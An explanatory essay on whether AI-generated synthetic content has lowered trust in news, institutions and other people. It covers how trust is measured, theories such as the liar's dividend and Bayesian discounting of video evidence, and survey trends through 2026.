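# Is synthetic content lowering trust in institutions, news and other people? Measurement and evidence

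## What trust is, how it is measured, and what "attributable" means

Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that generative AI has made or substantially altered. Since the tools that produce it became cheap and common in the early 2020s, many researchers, journalists and officials have worried that it makes people trust the news, public institutions and each other less. Trust in the news was falling long before then. In the United States, the share of adults with a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media fell from 72% in 1976 to 40% in 2020, according to Gallup (2023). Low trust today is therefore not, by itself, evidence that synthetic content has done damage. The hard part is estimating how much higher trust would be without it.

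Official definitions of synthetic content are a little wider than the one above. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a guide from the US standards agency, covers any information "significantly altered or generated by algorithms, including by AI", though it concentrates on cases where AI changes what people take the content to mean. Synthetic content need not be false, as when a newspaper runs an AI-made illustration above an accurate article. A deepfake is synthetic content that shows a real person or event falsely. Genuine material can also mislead when someone takes it out of context, as NIST notes. If a real photograph of an old flood circulates with a new caption, any distrust that follows is not attributable to AI.

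### Two kinds of trust and the questions that measure them

In the OECD chapter *Trust and social capital*, Algan favours defining trust as a person's belief that another person or an organisation will live up to her "expectations of positive behaviour". The chapter separates trust in institutions from trust between individuals. In practical terms, institutional trust is a person's readiness to rely on an organisation such as the press, a government or a court. Interpersonal trust is readiness to rely on other people, either in general or in particular.

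The best-known American question about trust in the news media comes from Gallup, which first asked it in 1972. Interviewers ask people how much "trust and confidence" they have in newspapers, television, radio and other mass media to report the news "fully, accurately, and fairly". People can answer "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not very much" or "none at all". Gallup's headline figure is the share who give one of the first two answers.

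Interviewers for the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey of American adults, name several institutions and ask how much confidence respondents have in "the people running these institutions". Respondents can answer "a great deal", "only some" or "hardly any". The press is one of the institutions, and its item is coded *conpress*. Because the question is about the people in charge, someone who thinks well of newspapers but badly of their owners could report little confidence.

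To compare countries, researchers often use the large annual survey run by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. In its *Digital News Report 2021 Questionnaire* (2021), people respond to the statement "I think you can trust most news most of the time" on a five-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Separate items cover the news that people themselves choose, news in social media and news in search engines. People also rate individual news brands from 0 (not at all trustworthy) to 10 (completely trustworthy). Another item is "I am concerned about what is real and what is fake on the internet". Agreement with that statement is a sign of worry, which differs from distrust because a person who worries about fakes may rely more heavily on a newspaper she knows.

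The standard question on interpersonal trust is older than any of these online items. Respondents choose between two views, that "most people can be trusted" and that "you can't be too careful" when you deal with others. Our World in Data's *Interpersonal Trust (%)* (2026) has General Social Survey answers to it from 1972 to 2018, with "depends" as a third reply. In *trustnv*, a version the survey has used since 2021, interviewers record "depends" only when a respondent volunteers it over the telephone.

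Some scholars think the trust question should offer more than two answers. The European Social Survey kept the traditional wording but moved to a scale from 0 to 10, and the American General Social Survey tried such a scale in 2024, in its item *trppl*. Uslaner, a political scientist, has defended the two-answer form. With either form, the question is about people in general, so it cannot measure a loss of trust in a particular person, such as the sender of an email that looks machine-written. Experimenters who study that case need separate ratings.

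These details of wording matter a lot. An older comparison in iMediaEthics' *Low trust in the Media?* compared Gallup's question with one from the Pew Research Center, another polling organisation. Pew found that 77% of Americans had "a lot" or "some" trust in information from national news organisations, and 82% in information from local ones. Gallup's figure has not been above 55% since the 1970s. The two organisations asked about different things and offered different answer options, and "some" trust is easier to grant than "a fair amount".

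The choice of which answers to count as trust can matter as much as the wording of the question. Of the 2,193 people asked about the press in the 2024 General Social Survey, 178 had a great deal of confidence and 818 had only some. Trust is 8% if only the first group counts and 45% if both do (based on raw counts, without the usual adjustments to match the population). A headline figure can also stay the same while opinion changes. Gallup reported 32% trust in the media in both 2016 and 2023, but the share with no trust at all rose from 27% to 39%.

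### Trust and trustworthiness

These questions all measure trust, not trustworthiness, which is whether the newspaper, court or stranger deserves to be relied on. The OECD describes trust in public institutions as an indicator of how people perceive the quality of those institutions, and those perceptions can be too favourable or too harsh.

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill said that "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim". She rejected the common assumption that more trust is always better, giving the example of people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and gave him their savings. In the Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she said that trust benefits the person who gives it only when it is well placed, though misplaced trust can be very useful to a swindler.

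A fall in trust can be a correct response to worse information. Suppose 95 of every 100 news clips on a video site were genuine last year and only 60 are genuine now. A viewer who trusts the site's clips less than she did is right to do so. If she also comes to doubt a broadcaster whose footage is as reliable as ever, she has made a mistake. Spillover is this second kind of loss, in which fakes or warnings about fakes reduce trust in genuine material. Researchers cannot separate the two kinds using only a survey that finds lower trust in "the news", because it does not measure how reliable the news was.

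Trust can also fall when nothing about the information has changed. Emily Bell argues in *The trust trap* (Columbia Journalism Review) that when populist governments deride legitimate news outlets, public trust in those outlets falls however strong their journalism is. She considers trust one of the least reliable measures of journalistic quality. That seems right, and it limits what trust surveys can be used for. Trust still matters, though, because people who disbelieve an accurate flood warning are in danger whatever the reason for their disbelief.

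### Discernment and general scepticism

Experimenters can come closer to measuring trustworthiness than pollsters can, because they choose the items and know which are genuine. They can therefore measure discernment, which is how much more often a person believes genuine items than false ones. General scepticism, by contrast, is lower belief in all items.

A reader who believes 80% of the genuine items she sees and 40% of the false ones has a discernment of 40 percentage points, the gap between the two. A year later, after hearing a great deal about deepfakes, she believes 60% of genuine items and 20% of false ones. A pollster would be right to say she has lost trust, but the gap is still 40 points, so she is as good as before at telling genuine items from false ones. If her belief in genuine items had fallen to 60% while her belief in false ones stayed at 40%, her discernment would have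 halved to 20 points.

Whether she is better or worse off depends on how much of what she reads is false. If 90 of every 100 items are genuine, she used to make 22 mistakes (18 genuine items rejected and 4 false ones believed) and now makes 38 (36 and 2). If only 10 in 100 are genuine, her new caution cuts her mistakes from 38 to 22. It makes no difference to the total when half the items are false. These totals count both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but often they are not. Believing a fake call from one's bank may do far more harm than ignoring a real one. Still, for someone who mostly reads established news, a general rise in scepticism is likely to do more harm than good.

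### Tools for tracking change

In a repeated poll, researchers ask a new sample of people the same question each time. In a panel, they return to the same people, so they can see who changed their mind. In a randomised experiment, they randomly assign who sees something, such as a deepfake or a warning label, and then compare the groups. Any other differences between the groups should be due to chance.

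Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages, so a fall from 40% to 30% is ten percentage points, even though the figure has fallen by a quarter. The standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out the answers in a sample are, and researchers use it as a common unit to compare studies with different scales. If answers on a 0-to-10 scale have an SD of 2, an effect of 0.1 SD is a shift of 0.2 on that scale.

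Small changes in poll results may not reflect real changes in opinion. Gallup interviewed a random sample of 1,016 adults by telephone in September 2023 and reported a margin of sampling error of ±4 percentage points, so the drop from 34% in 2022 to 32% could easily be chance. The Reuters Institute recruits people online to fill quotas for age, gender and region, so it cannot calculate a conventional margin of error. Its *Methodology* uses the rule of thumb that differences of 2 points or less are not meaningful.

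Changes in method or question wording can also look like changes in opinion. Until 2020 the Reuters Institute left out people who had consumed no news in the past month. It has included them since 2021, which alone moved some British, American and Australian figures by a point or two. According to NORC, the research organisation behind the General Social Survey, the Harris polling firm used six variations of its original confidence question, while the survey's own version stayed the same.

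### What "attributable" means

The attributable decline is the difference between trust as it is and trust as it would have been without synthetic content. Written as a subtraction:

attributable decline = (trust now, in a world without synthetic content) − (trust now, as measured)

The decline attributable to synthetic content can be smaller or larger than the fall that a poll records over time. *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026) reports that Gallup's figure for trust in the US media was 40% in 2020 and 33% in 2026, a fall of 7 points. The attributable decline depends on what trust would have been in 2026 without synthetic content. If it would have been 33% anyway, the attributable decline is zero and other causes explain the whole fall. If it would have been 36%, synthetic content accounts for 3 of the 7 points. If it would have recovered to 42%, the attributable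 decline is 9 points, more than the observed fall.

For the same reason, a rise in trust does not show that synthetic content isn't lowering it. Saad (2026), in *U.S. Media Trust*, found that trust in 2026 was slightly above the previous year's record low, mainly because of a sharp increase among Republicans. Synthetic content could have lowered trust throughout that year while something else raised it by more.

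Nobody can observe the world without synthetic content. That world would lack not only deepfakes but also the news stories about them, the school lessons on spotting them and the labels on AI-made images. If those warnings lower trust in genuine material, the loss is part of the attributable decline, even if no fake fooled anybody. The attributable decline also includes any loss from the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gains by falsely calling true and damaging evidence fake, because a politician could hardly dismiss a real recording as AI-made if AI could not make recordings.

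Average trust can also fall through a composition effect, in which people move to less trusted sources, even if no source loses trust. If readers leave newspapers for social media feeds that they trust less, their average trust in the news they use will drop. How much of that drop is attributable to synthetic content depends on why they moved.

### The three answers in dispute

One view is that synthetic content erodes trust, so that people trust the news, institutions or one another less than they would have without it. Another is that it amplifies an older decline, meaning that it causes a larger drop in trust where distrust was already high. Evidence that distrustful people have become more distrustful does not establish amplification, since they may have done so anyway. The third view is that synthetic content has had little effect so far, and that politics, economic change and the shift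 of news to online platforms explain most or all of what the surveys record.

Erosion and amplification can both occur. Synthetic content might lower nearly everyone's trust a little and lower it most among people who were already distrustful. The effect may also vary with the kind of trust. For example, fakes might barely affect confidence in courts but make people warier of messages from strangers.

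The third view is partly a claim about size. An attributable decline of one percentage point would represent a great many people in a large country, but it would be too small for the Reuters Institute or Gallup to detect in a single year's results. Anyone who cites such polls as evidence that synthetic content has had little effect can conclude at most that any effect is not large.

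## Theories of how fakes could lower trust in genuine material

A modest effect on trust is easier to find if researchers know where to look. Several scholars have explained how fakes could make people doubt genuine recordings and documents, but they disagree about who would become more doubtful, and of what. Others expect most people to change little. Nearly all of these scholars wrote before convincing fake video was cheap to make, so some of their premises hold up better today than others.

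### The liar's dividend

Two American law professors, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, named the liar's dividend. Their 2019 paper, *Deep Fakes*, surveyed the harms that deepfakes might do, most of which happen only if somebody believes a fake. The liar's dividend requires only that people know fakes exist, and the more they have learned about deepfakes, the more credible a false denial sounds. Lessons and news stories about fakes could therefore help liars. They also described a riskier tactic, in which the accused person makes a fake that appears to contradict the evidence against him.

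They also expected fakes to amplify existing distrust of institutions, particularly where "strong narratives of distrust already exist". For example, a fake video of FBI agents discussing how to abuse their powers would reach people who were ready to believe it. They thought news organisations might also hold back genuine footage of disturbing events for fear that it was fake. The public would then lose true information even if its trust in the news hadn't changed.

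Chesney and Citron finished a draft in July 2018, when making a deepfake still took some effort. A *New York Times* reporter who made one around that time used 1,861 images of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt, and the video was only semi-realistic. Chesney and Citron predicted that easier tools would spread quickly because only know-how was scarce. Such tools did spread quickly, and experimenters have since tested whether falsely calling genuine material a deepfake works.

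### Recordings as a check on testimony

In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, the philosopher Regina Rini (2020) also worries more about disbelief than about deception. She starts from testimony, meaning what people say they have seen or heard. Believing other people is usually reasonable, partly because speakers who get caught lying lose their reputations, and recordings make them more likely to get caught. Rini uses the term "acute correction" for cases where a recording exposes false testimony. Richard Nixon, for example, denied any part in the Watergate cover-up for months until a tape from his own office proved otherwise, and he resigned within weeks.

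She considers a second, less visible effect more important, which she calls passive regulation. Anyone who describes a public event knows that a camera may have recorded it, so even a dishonest witness has a reason to be accurate. Because of these two effects, she describes recordings as an "epistemic backstop", a check on what people say.

Suppose a damaging tape of a president emerges late in a campaign and he insists it is a deepfake. Experts argue about it on television for weeks, and most voters side with their party. Rini calls such an episode a backstop crisis. Even if the tape was genuine, everyone has now seen that a public figure can plausibly dispute a recording. After enough of these crises, she argues, people will treat a recording as they treat a painting, which is only as reliable as the person who made it. Witnesses will then have less reason to fear that a recording will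 contradict them, and may become less careful about the truth.

If witnesses became less honest, trusting them less would be the correct response rather than a spillover. Interpersonal trust would also suffer, since strangers' accounts would deserve less belief. But this part of the theory has the least support. Rini calls her claims about the consequences "speculative and somewhat vague", and offers no data for her suspicion that people have lied less since recording became widespread.

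An obvious objection is that people have known about doctored photographs for decades, and testimony has survived. Rini gives four replies:

- Video feels more like real life than a still image does, so losing confidence in it would be more disturbing.
- Fakers can now answer a challenge quickly. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign dismissed a reporter's claim that its manager had grabbed her, on the grounds that no camera had captured it. Journalists then found two videos from different angles. These were convincing because nobody could have faked both overnight.
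- Machine learning lets fakers produce videos in bulk, as they already do with false news articles.
- Video has itself been the check on suspicious photographs.

The last reply seems the best because it explains why Photoshop did so little damage. If it is correct, easily made fake video also weakens photographs as evidence.

### How much less a video tells its viewer

Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, explains the argument using Fallis's comparison with snakes. Some harmless king snakes look very like venomous coral snakes. Where there are no king snakes, the colouring is a reliable sign of venom. The more king snakes there are, the less reliable that sign is to a predator, although the coral snakes are as venomous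 as ever. In an interview for Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Fallis said that if fakes became cheap and easy, videos would be "no more probative, than a drawing".

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how large the loss would be. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a politician took a bribe. If he did, a genuine video of it appears 60% of the time. If no genuine video exists, someone circulates a convincing fake with probability *f*, whether or not the politician is guilty. The viewer sees a video and cannot tell whether it is genuine.

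Take 1,000 accusations like this one, 500 of them true. The true ones produce 300 genuine videos. If *f* is 1%, fakers add 2 videos in the 200 true cases that have no genuine one, and 5 in the 500 false cases. The politician is guilty in 302 of the 307 cases with a video, so the viewer should be about 98% sure. If *f* is 20%, fakers add 40 videos in the true cases and 100 in the false ones. The politician is then guilty in 340 of 440 cases, or about 77%. In general:

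belief after seeing a video = (0.6 + 0.4*f*) ÷ (0.6 + 1.4*f*)

| Chance of a fake where no genuine video exists (*f*) | Belief after seeing a video |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 77.3% |
| 50% | 61.5% |
| 100% | 50.0% |

The drop from 98% to 77% is rational. A viewer who stayed 98% sure when *f* was 20% would be far too confident, because she would be wrong about 23% of the time.

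A discount is excessive when it is larger than *f* justifies. If *f* is 1% but news stories have convinced the viewer that it is 20%, she will be only 77% sure of accusations that are true 98% of the time, and the 21-point difference is spillover. Her discount would also be excessive if *f* were 20% and she ignored videos completely, leaving her belief at 50%. Ignoring them would be justified only if a fake appeared every time there was no genuine video.

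The same numbers show why the liar's dividend should grow as fakes become more common. Suppose that innocent politicians always call the video a fake and guilty ones do so half the time. A denial should then lower the viewer's belief from 98% to 97% if *f* is 1%, but from 77% to 63% if *f* is 20%. If the guilty deny as often as the innocent, a denial is not evidence, and a viewer swayed by it is mistaken.

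The size of *f* therefore matters a great deal. In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) reply to Fallis that false positives (videos of things that never happened) can become more common while the threat to knowledge stays negligible. The example supports this when fakes are very rare to begin with. If *f* rises tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, the viewer's belief falls only from 99.98% to 99.83%.

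The value of *f* also varies from one video to another. Harris argues that the danger depends on how likely a convincing and relevant fake is to appear in a given setting, which in turn depends on people's motives as well as their tools. A faker has far more reason to show a politician using a slur than saying something bland, so viewers should be warier of a scandalous clip than of a dull one. How much a viewer should believe a video also depends on her skill at spotting fakes. If the viewer above could spot half of the fakes without ever rejecting a genuine video, her belief at an *f* of 20% would be 86%, not 77%.

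### A discount on all digital evidence

Emilio Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, goes further than Fallis. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026), he argues that as synthetic content becomes ubiquitous, societies "may rationally discount digital evidence altogether". His main reason is that fakers can now manufacture the context as well as the video, including the accounts that share it, the documents that support it and the conversations in which people vouch for it. This matters because viewers often check one piece of evidence against another. Two videos from different angles are much stronger evidence than one only if the same person could not easily have faked both.

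Ferrara describes two ways a society could go wrong. People could believe convincing fakes (credulity), or they could believe nothing, including true evidence (cynicism). He also expects an "epistemic tax", the extra time and money everyone would spend establishing what happened. He reports that employers already face something like it with expense claims, because a quick look no longer exposes an AI-made receipt. Honest employees may then have to prove that their expenses are real.

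His paper is conceptual. It includes recorded cases as illustrations but does not measure trust, and the word "altogether" is too strong. In the bribery example, ignoring video completely is rational only when *f* reaches 100%. Anonymous clips that damage a candidate on the eve of an election might come fairly close to that, but video in general does not. His claim would be more defensible if it were based on the effort of checking. If a clip is weak evidence and takes an hour to check, a busy person may reasonably ignore it, even though it has some value as evidence.

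### The case that little will change

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown because demand limits the spread of misinformation much more than supply does. False stories were already plentiful and free before generative AI, yet the average internet user consumed very few of them. A small, very active group consumes most of them, and its members tend to be strong partisans or to have little trust in institutions. More supply would not increase demand or the time people have to read.

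They make a similar argument about quality. Most people get their news from a few familiar outlets and so would rarely see a better-made fake. Generative AI may also improve accurate journalism. They estimate that, because reliable content is so much more common, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content for misinformation to outweigh it.

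Much of this is about whether people will believe more falsehoods, but Rini fears a backstop crisis, which would need only one famous disputed tape that news organisations publicised widely. Simon, Altay and Mercier do respond to the liar's dividend, though. They argue that it does not depend on the technology, and point out that Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape before most people had heard of deepfakes. They think that partisanship and existing trust in the accused person matter more than how easily someone could have made a fake.

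Another defence is to judge videos by their source. Harris argues that people can still learn from videos that reach them through trusted channels, even if fakes are common elsewhere. In the bribery example, *f* might be 20% for clips from unknown accounts and well under 1% for a careful broadcaster. A viewer who knows this can discount clips from unknown accounts heavily and the broadcaster's hardly at all. Some economists go further and model trusted outlets as gaining from the spread of fakes, because reliable information becomes scarcer. However, a person who ignores unfamiliar sources will miss true reports from them.

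Truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine set out in 2014, is also a psychological reason to expect little change. It holds that people normally believe what others tell them without considering whether it is false. They become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie, a story that does not fit the facts, or a warning from a third party. This habit usually serves them well because most people are honest most of the time. Levine developed the theory to explain conversations, so applying it to online video is an extrapolation. Rini draws on a similar idea from the philosophy of photography, that viewers believe photographs by default.

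If the theory does carry over, better fakes would not necessarily make people more sceptical, because a perfect fake lacks the flaws that make viewers suspicious of a crude one. Undetected fakes would deceive people, who would become more doubtful mainly because of exposed fakes and warnings.

### Which premises have held

Of the sceptics' premises, those about technology have held up least well. Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that Photoshop had long allowed people to make convincing fakes, but ordinary users could never use Photoshop to make a fake video of a politician speaking. They also set aside as "entirely speculative" the possibility that chatbots would form relationships with people and then mislead them. Three years later, Ferrara described conversational agents that build rapport with victims and guide them through a fraud step by step.

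Fallis's condition that fakes become cheap and easy to make now holds for short clips, which anyone can generate from a typed description. Generators are also much better than they were when Rini wrote in 2020 that deepfakes were not entirely convincing, and when Harris still found them relatively unconvincing in 2022. The review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* cites a 2021 experiment by Köbis and colleagues in which people already could not tell deepfakes from real videos better than chance and overestimated their ability to do so.

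The premises about people have held up better. Attention is still limited, and someone who makes a thousand videos must still get people to watch them. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that the outsized effects many had predicted did not happen. That counts against the idea that easily made fakes would quickly overwhelm voters. It is weaker evidence about trust, because an election can go ahead undisturbed while voters become more doubtful of genuine footage. In *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, Sorell (2022) disputes the assumption that technical quality makes a political fake believable. If he is right, *f* in the relevant sense has risen less than the number of realistic fakes, because many of them show things that few people would believe.

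Simon, Altay and Mercier rely mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and say the effects could be worse elsewhere. Rini was thinking five or ten years ahead, so it is too early to rule out the crisis she described.

Both camps see a risk in raising public concern about fakes. Simon, Altay and Mercier warn that excessive alarm about AI could itself reduce trust in accurate news, and Chesney and Citron feared that liars would find it easier to exploit a public that knew more about fakes.

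### What each theory predicts

If Chesney and Citron are right, falsely calling a recording a deepfake should help the person caught on it, and help more when the audience has heard more about deepfakes. If Simon, Altay and Mercier are right, the audience's party loyalties and existing trust in the accused should matter more than what it knows about the technology.

Rini's theory implies that video will lose its advantage over written accounts, so that a denial eventually works about as well against a video as against a newspaper's written report of the same event. Belief in genuine recordings should also fall after well-publicised disputes about whether a recording is real, even among people who have never been fooled by a fake.

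If Fallis and Harris are both right, a rational public would discount scandalous clips from unknown accounts the most and footage from careful broadcasters very little. An equal drop in credibility for every source would suggest that people are discounting too much, and would be closer to the future Ferrara describes. He expects people to rely more on authenticated channels, corrections to take longer, institutions to spend more on verification, and public figures to dismiss true evidence as fake more often.

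Truth-default theory suggests that people who watch a fake without realising it should trust genuine videos as much as before, while people who are warned about fakes should trust genuine videos less, even if they never see a fake. Experimenters can test this by comparing the two groups directly.

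## Long-running surveys of trust in news and institutions

If synthetic content has greatly lowered trust, the long-running polls should show a drop after it became common. Since the summer of 2022, almost anyone has been able to make a realistic image by typing a description. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and in 2025 it became easy to generate short videos of people speaking.

Most of the decline in Americans' trust in the mass media had happened by 2020. Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.* reports that between 68% and 72% of Americans trusted the mass media in the 1970s. Gallup did not ask the question between 1976 and 1997, when the figure was 53%, so its polls cannot show when in those two decades the 19-point drop occurred. Trust then fell to 44% in 2004 and 40% in 2020.

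Recent readings from Gallup and the Reuters Institute look like this:

| Year | Gallup: US adults who trust the media (September) | Reuters Institute: average across countries (January–February) | New tools that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 36% | 44% | |
| 2022 | 34% | 42% | Image generators, then ChatGPT, which came out after both polls |
| 2023 | 32% | 40% | |
| 2024 | 31% | 40% | |
| 2025 | 28% | 40% | Easy video with speech, after the Reuters Institute's poll |
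| 2026 | 33% | 37% | |

Gallup's trust figure fell 11 points in the four years before ChatGPT, from 45% in 2018 to 34% in September 2022. In the four years since, it has fallen by one point. This comparison is weaker evidence against the idea that synthetic content erodes trust than it seems, because the 2018 reading was the highest in a decade. Two years earlier, the figure had been 32%.

A slightly better method is to extend the trend in the older readings and check whether later ones fall below it. Trust fell by 10 points between 2004 and 2022, or a little over half a point a year. At that rate, it would have been about 32% in both 2025 and 2026. The actual figure was 4 points lower in 2025 and 1 point higher in 2026. If the trend line instead starts in 2020, when trust was falling by 3 points a year, both readings are well above it. An analyst could therefore attribute to synthetic content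 a 4-point fall in trust, no change, or a rise, depending on the years chosen. An effect would have to be much larger than the changes in the table to appear whichever years were used.

In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans with no trust at all in the media fell from 39% in 2023 to 36% in 2024 (as Gallup reported in *Americans' Trust in Media Remains at Trend Low*) and 34% in 2025. Over the same period, the headline trust figure fell to its record low and more people chose "not very much". The decline in the no-trust group is small enough to be chance, but it doesn't fit the idea that distrust has been deepening, with fakes turning doubters into people who believe nothing.

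Differences by age are also relevant, because younger adults get more of their news from the feeds where synthetic content circulates. In the early 2000s, adults of all ages trusted the media about equally, at just above 50%. Between 2023 and 2025, 43% of people aged 65 and over trusted it, compared with no more than 28% in any younger group. Gallup found that the gap had become particularly stark over the past decade, so much of it probably opened before 2022. The gap fits a long shift in how younger people get news at least as well as it fits a sudden effect of AI.

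### The fall in the Reuters Institute's global figure

The Reuters Institute's average across countries is more useful here than any one country's figure, because political upheaval in one country has little effect on it. The average fell by 4 points between early 2021 and early 2023. Half of that fall came before the AI tools of 2022 existed, and the other half had occurred by about two months after ChatGPT's release. Trust had risen during the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, so the later decline was partly a return to normal.

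The figure then stayed at 40% for three years, while hundreds of millions of people began using chatbots, AI-made pictures became common on social media, and newspapers ran many stories about deepfakes. It is possible, but not very likely, that all this had a large and immediate effect on trust in news, because something else would have had to cancel it out almost exactly each year.

In early 2026 the average dropped to 37%, and trust fell in 29 of the 48 markets. The drop is larger than the 2-point differences that the Reuters Institute treats as meaningless in a single country, and an average across 48 samples is much steadier than any one of them. The timing is the best support for the erosion view in any of these surveys, because this was the first reading after convincing fake video became easy to make. Rini argues that video has been the check on photographs and testimony, which is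 also a reason to expect fake video to matter more than fake text.

The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* instead attributes the fall to politics, attacks on the press, a worse information environment and a shift of audiences towards online platforms. This explanation does not rule out synthetic content as a cause, because it circulates on those platforms and could be part of the worse information environment. The explanation is an informed judgement by people who know the countries well, and the Reuters Institute did not estimate how much each cause contributed.

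Trust fell in some markets but not in 19 others, and politics explains this uneven pattern better than synthetic content does. Elections and attacks on journalists differ from country to country, whereas the same video tools became available nearly everywhere within a few months. If those tools were the main cause, trust should have changed similarly everywhere, unless local events hid the change or people in some countries saw far more fakes. Synthetic content could still have had a small effect in every country, since local events could easily hide it.

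### Individual brands and the drift to social media

The Reuters Institute also found that trust in individual news brands fell far less than trust in news overall. Those brands publish most of the news, but the two measures can change by different amounts because people have different things in mind when they answer each question. Someone may rate the BBC exactly as she did last year but no longer agree that she can "trust most news most of the time" if more of what she now thinks of as news comes from strangers' social media accounts.

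One possible reason is the composition effect, a shift of audiences towards less trusted sources. Its size is easy to estimate roughly. The share of people using social media for news rose by about 3 percentage points, and trust in news there is about 15 points lower than in other news. If the people who moved came to trust the news 15 points less, the change in the average would be:

0.03 × 15 points = 0.45 points

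That is about half a point, or roughly 15%, of the 3-point fall. A fifth of the population would have had to move to social media in a single year to account for the whole fall.

Some of the estimate's assumptions make it too high and others too low. It assumes that people trust the news less because they moved. If the people who moved already distrusted the news, their answers would not have changed and the true effect would be smaller than half a point. It also assumes that people judge "most news" by the news they use, although many may be thinking of television bulletins they never watch.

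The estimate could also be too low, because it counts only new users, and people who were already on social media may have come to rely on it more. If 40% of the population already used it for news and moved a further fifth of their news reading there, this would add 0.4 × 0.2 × 15, or 1.2 points, and the composition effect would account for more than half of the fall. So half a point is a reasonable central guess, but the effect could be larger.

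Synthetic content could still account for some of the remaining decline in trust. If people heavily discounted anonymous clips but hardly discounted careful broadcasts, the Reuters Institute would get roughly the results it did, with trust in individual brands holding steady and trust in "most news" falling. The same results would follow if people were tired of influencers, or of politicians attacking "the media" in general terms. The brand ratings do count against Ferrara's broader prediction that people will discount digital evidence whatever its source.

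In the United States, however, most of the national outlets in the Reuters Institute's survey lost trust in 2026, with large drops for CBS and Fox, according to NewscastStudio's *Local news outperforms network brands' trust levels* (2026). Local television news remained the most trusted source, at 56%, down from 59%. Changes at CBS and Fox, or in how each party's supporters see them, are a more plausible explanation for their large drops than fakes, since it is hard to see why fakes would damage those two in particular.

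Americans' distrust of information about the government from social media and video sites fell between 2020 and 2026, according to *State of the Facts 2026* (2026). The survey of about 1,000 adults was run by AP-NORC, a polling centre of the Associated Press and NORC. The share with little or no trust in such information from social media fell from 71% in 2020 to 66% in 2024 and 64% in 2026. For YouTube and similar sites, it fell from 71% to 63% and then 57%, while fake video was becoming easy to make. If synthetic content were doing broad damage to trust, the damage should appear on these platforms first. The fall in distrust doesn't necessarily mean the platforms became more reliable, because people tend to trust what they use, and the share of Americans who get information about the government from video sites every day rose from 19% to 31% over the same period.

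### Why American polls disagree about 2026

Anyone who wants to argue that American trust in news has recently collapsed, or recovered, can find a reputable poll to support it.

| Pollster | What counts as trust | Earlier reading | Later reading | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | Agrees that "most news" can be trusted most of the time | 30% (early 2025) | 25% (early 2026) | −5 |
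| SSRS | High confidence in the mass media | 18% (2025) | 15% (March 2026) | −3 |
| AP-NORC | High trust in national newspapers on government | 18% (summer 2024) | 20% (summer 2026) | +2 |
| Gallup | "Great deal" or "fair amount" of trust in the mass media | 28% (September 2025) | 33% (September 2026) | +5 |
| Pew | "A lot" or "some" trust in national news organisations | 56% (September 2025) | 62% (September 2026) | +6 |

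The Pew figures come from *Americans' Trust in News Organizations Up Since Last Year* (Eddy, 2026). The figures for SSRS, a commercial polling company, come from *The Publics Views on the Value of Federal Statistics 2026* (2026).

Differences in survey dates explain much of the disagreement. The Reuters Institute compared one winter with the next, whereas Gallup and Pew compared one September with another. Pew also ran a survey in March 2025, when 67% of Americans trusted national news organisations, compared with 56% that September and 62% in September 2026. If trust fell during 2025 and recovered during 2026, the Reuters Institute would have recorded the fall, and Gallup and Pew the recovery. The SSRS poll of 19–22 March 2026 may have been too early to show any recovery.

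The recovery may have come quite late. In June 2026, Gallup found record-low confidence in both television news and newspapers, according to *Public Confidence in TV News and Newspapers at Record Lows, Gallup Finds* (Bannister, 2026), an article on the conservative site NewsBusters.

 Gallup uses a different question for that series, about confidence in each institution, so the June and September results are not strictly comparable.

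The surveys also word their questions differently. Pew asks about national news organisations, which most people will take to mean established outlets, while the Reuters Institute asks about "most news", whatever its source. Someone who saw many AI-made clips in 2026 might say she trusts most news less and established outlets more. But if many people felt that way, their trust in social media should have fallen, and Eddy found it virtually unchanged from the year before.

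Then there is chance. Gallup's margin of error is ±4 points for a single poll, but the margin on the difference between two polls is larger, because both readings could be off:

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points

Gallup's 5-point rise is inside that margin, so on its own it is weak evidence that trust rose. Pew's separate 6-point rise in the same month makes a real increase more likely. The Reuters Institute's 5-point fall should be treated with similar caution, although its online samples have no conventional margin of error. Its American figure was also about as low in early 2022, at 26%, before ChatGPT existed.

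The party results are clearer. Fischer reports that the share of Republicans who trust the media rose from 8% to 22% in a year, while the share of Democrats went from 51% to 50%. With perhaps 280 Republicans in each poll, the margin of error on the change is about 7 or 8 points, so a 14-point rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. If 28% of adults call themselves Republicans, they added about 4 points to the national figure. Most of the rest came from independents, whose trust rose from 27% to 31%.

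Pew found modest increases among supporters of both parties. Pew and Gallup classify independents differently, which helps reconcile their results. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as supporters of that party, while Gallup reports independents separately.

Synthetic content gives no reason to expect Republican trust to nearly triple in a year. The rise is also hard to reconcile with amplification, which predicts that the most distrustful group would lose the most trust, although this is a weak test because a figure of 8% has very little room to fall. The rise does show that political events can move one party's trust by 14 points in 12 months. The politics of the American press were unusually turbulent at the time. *U.S. Media Freedom* (Vigers, 2026) found that 69% of Americans thought their media had a lot of freedom, the lowest figure Gallup has recorded.

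### Trust in government and other institutions
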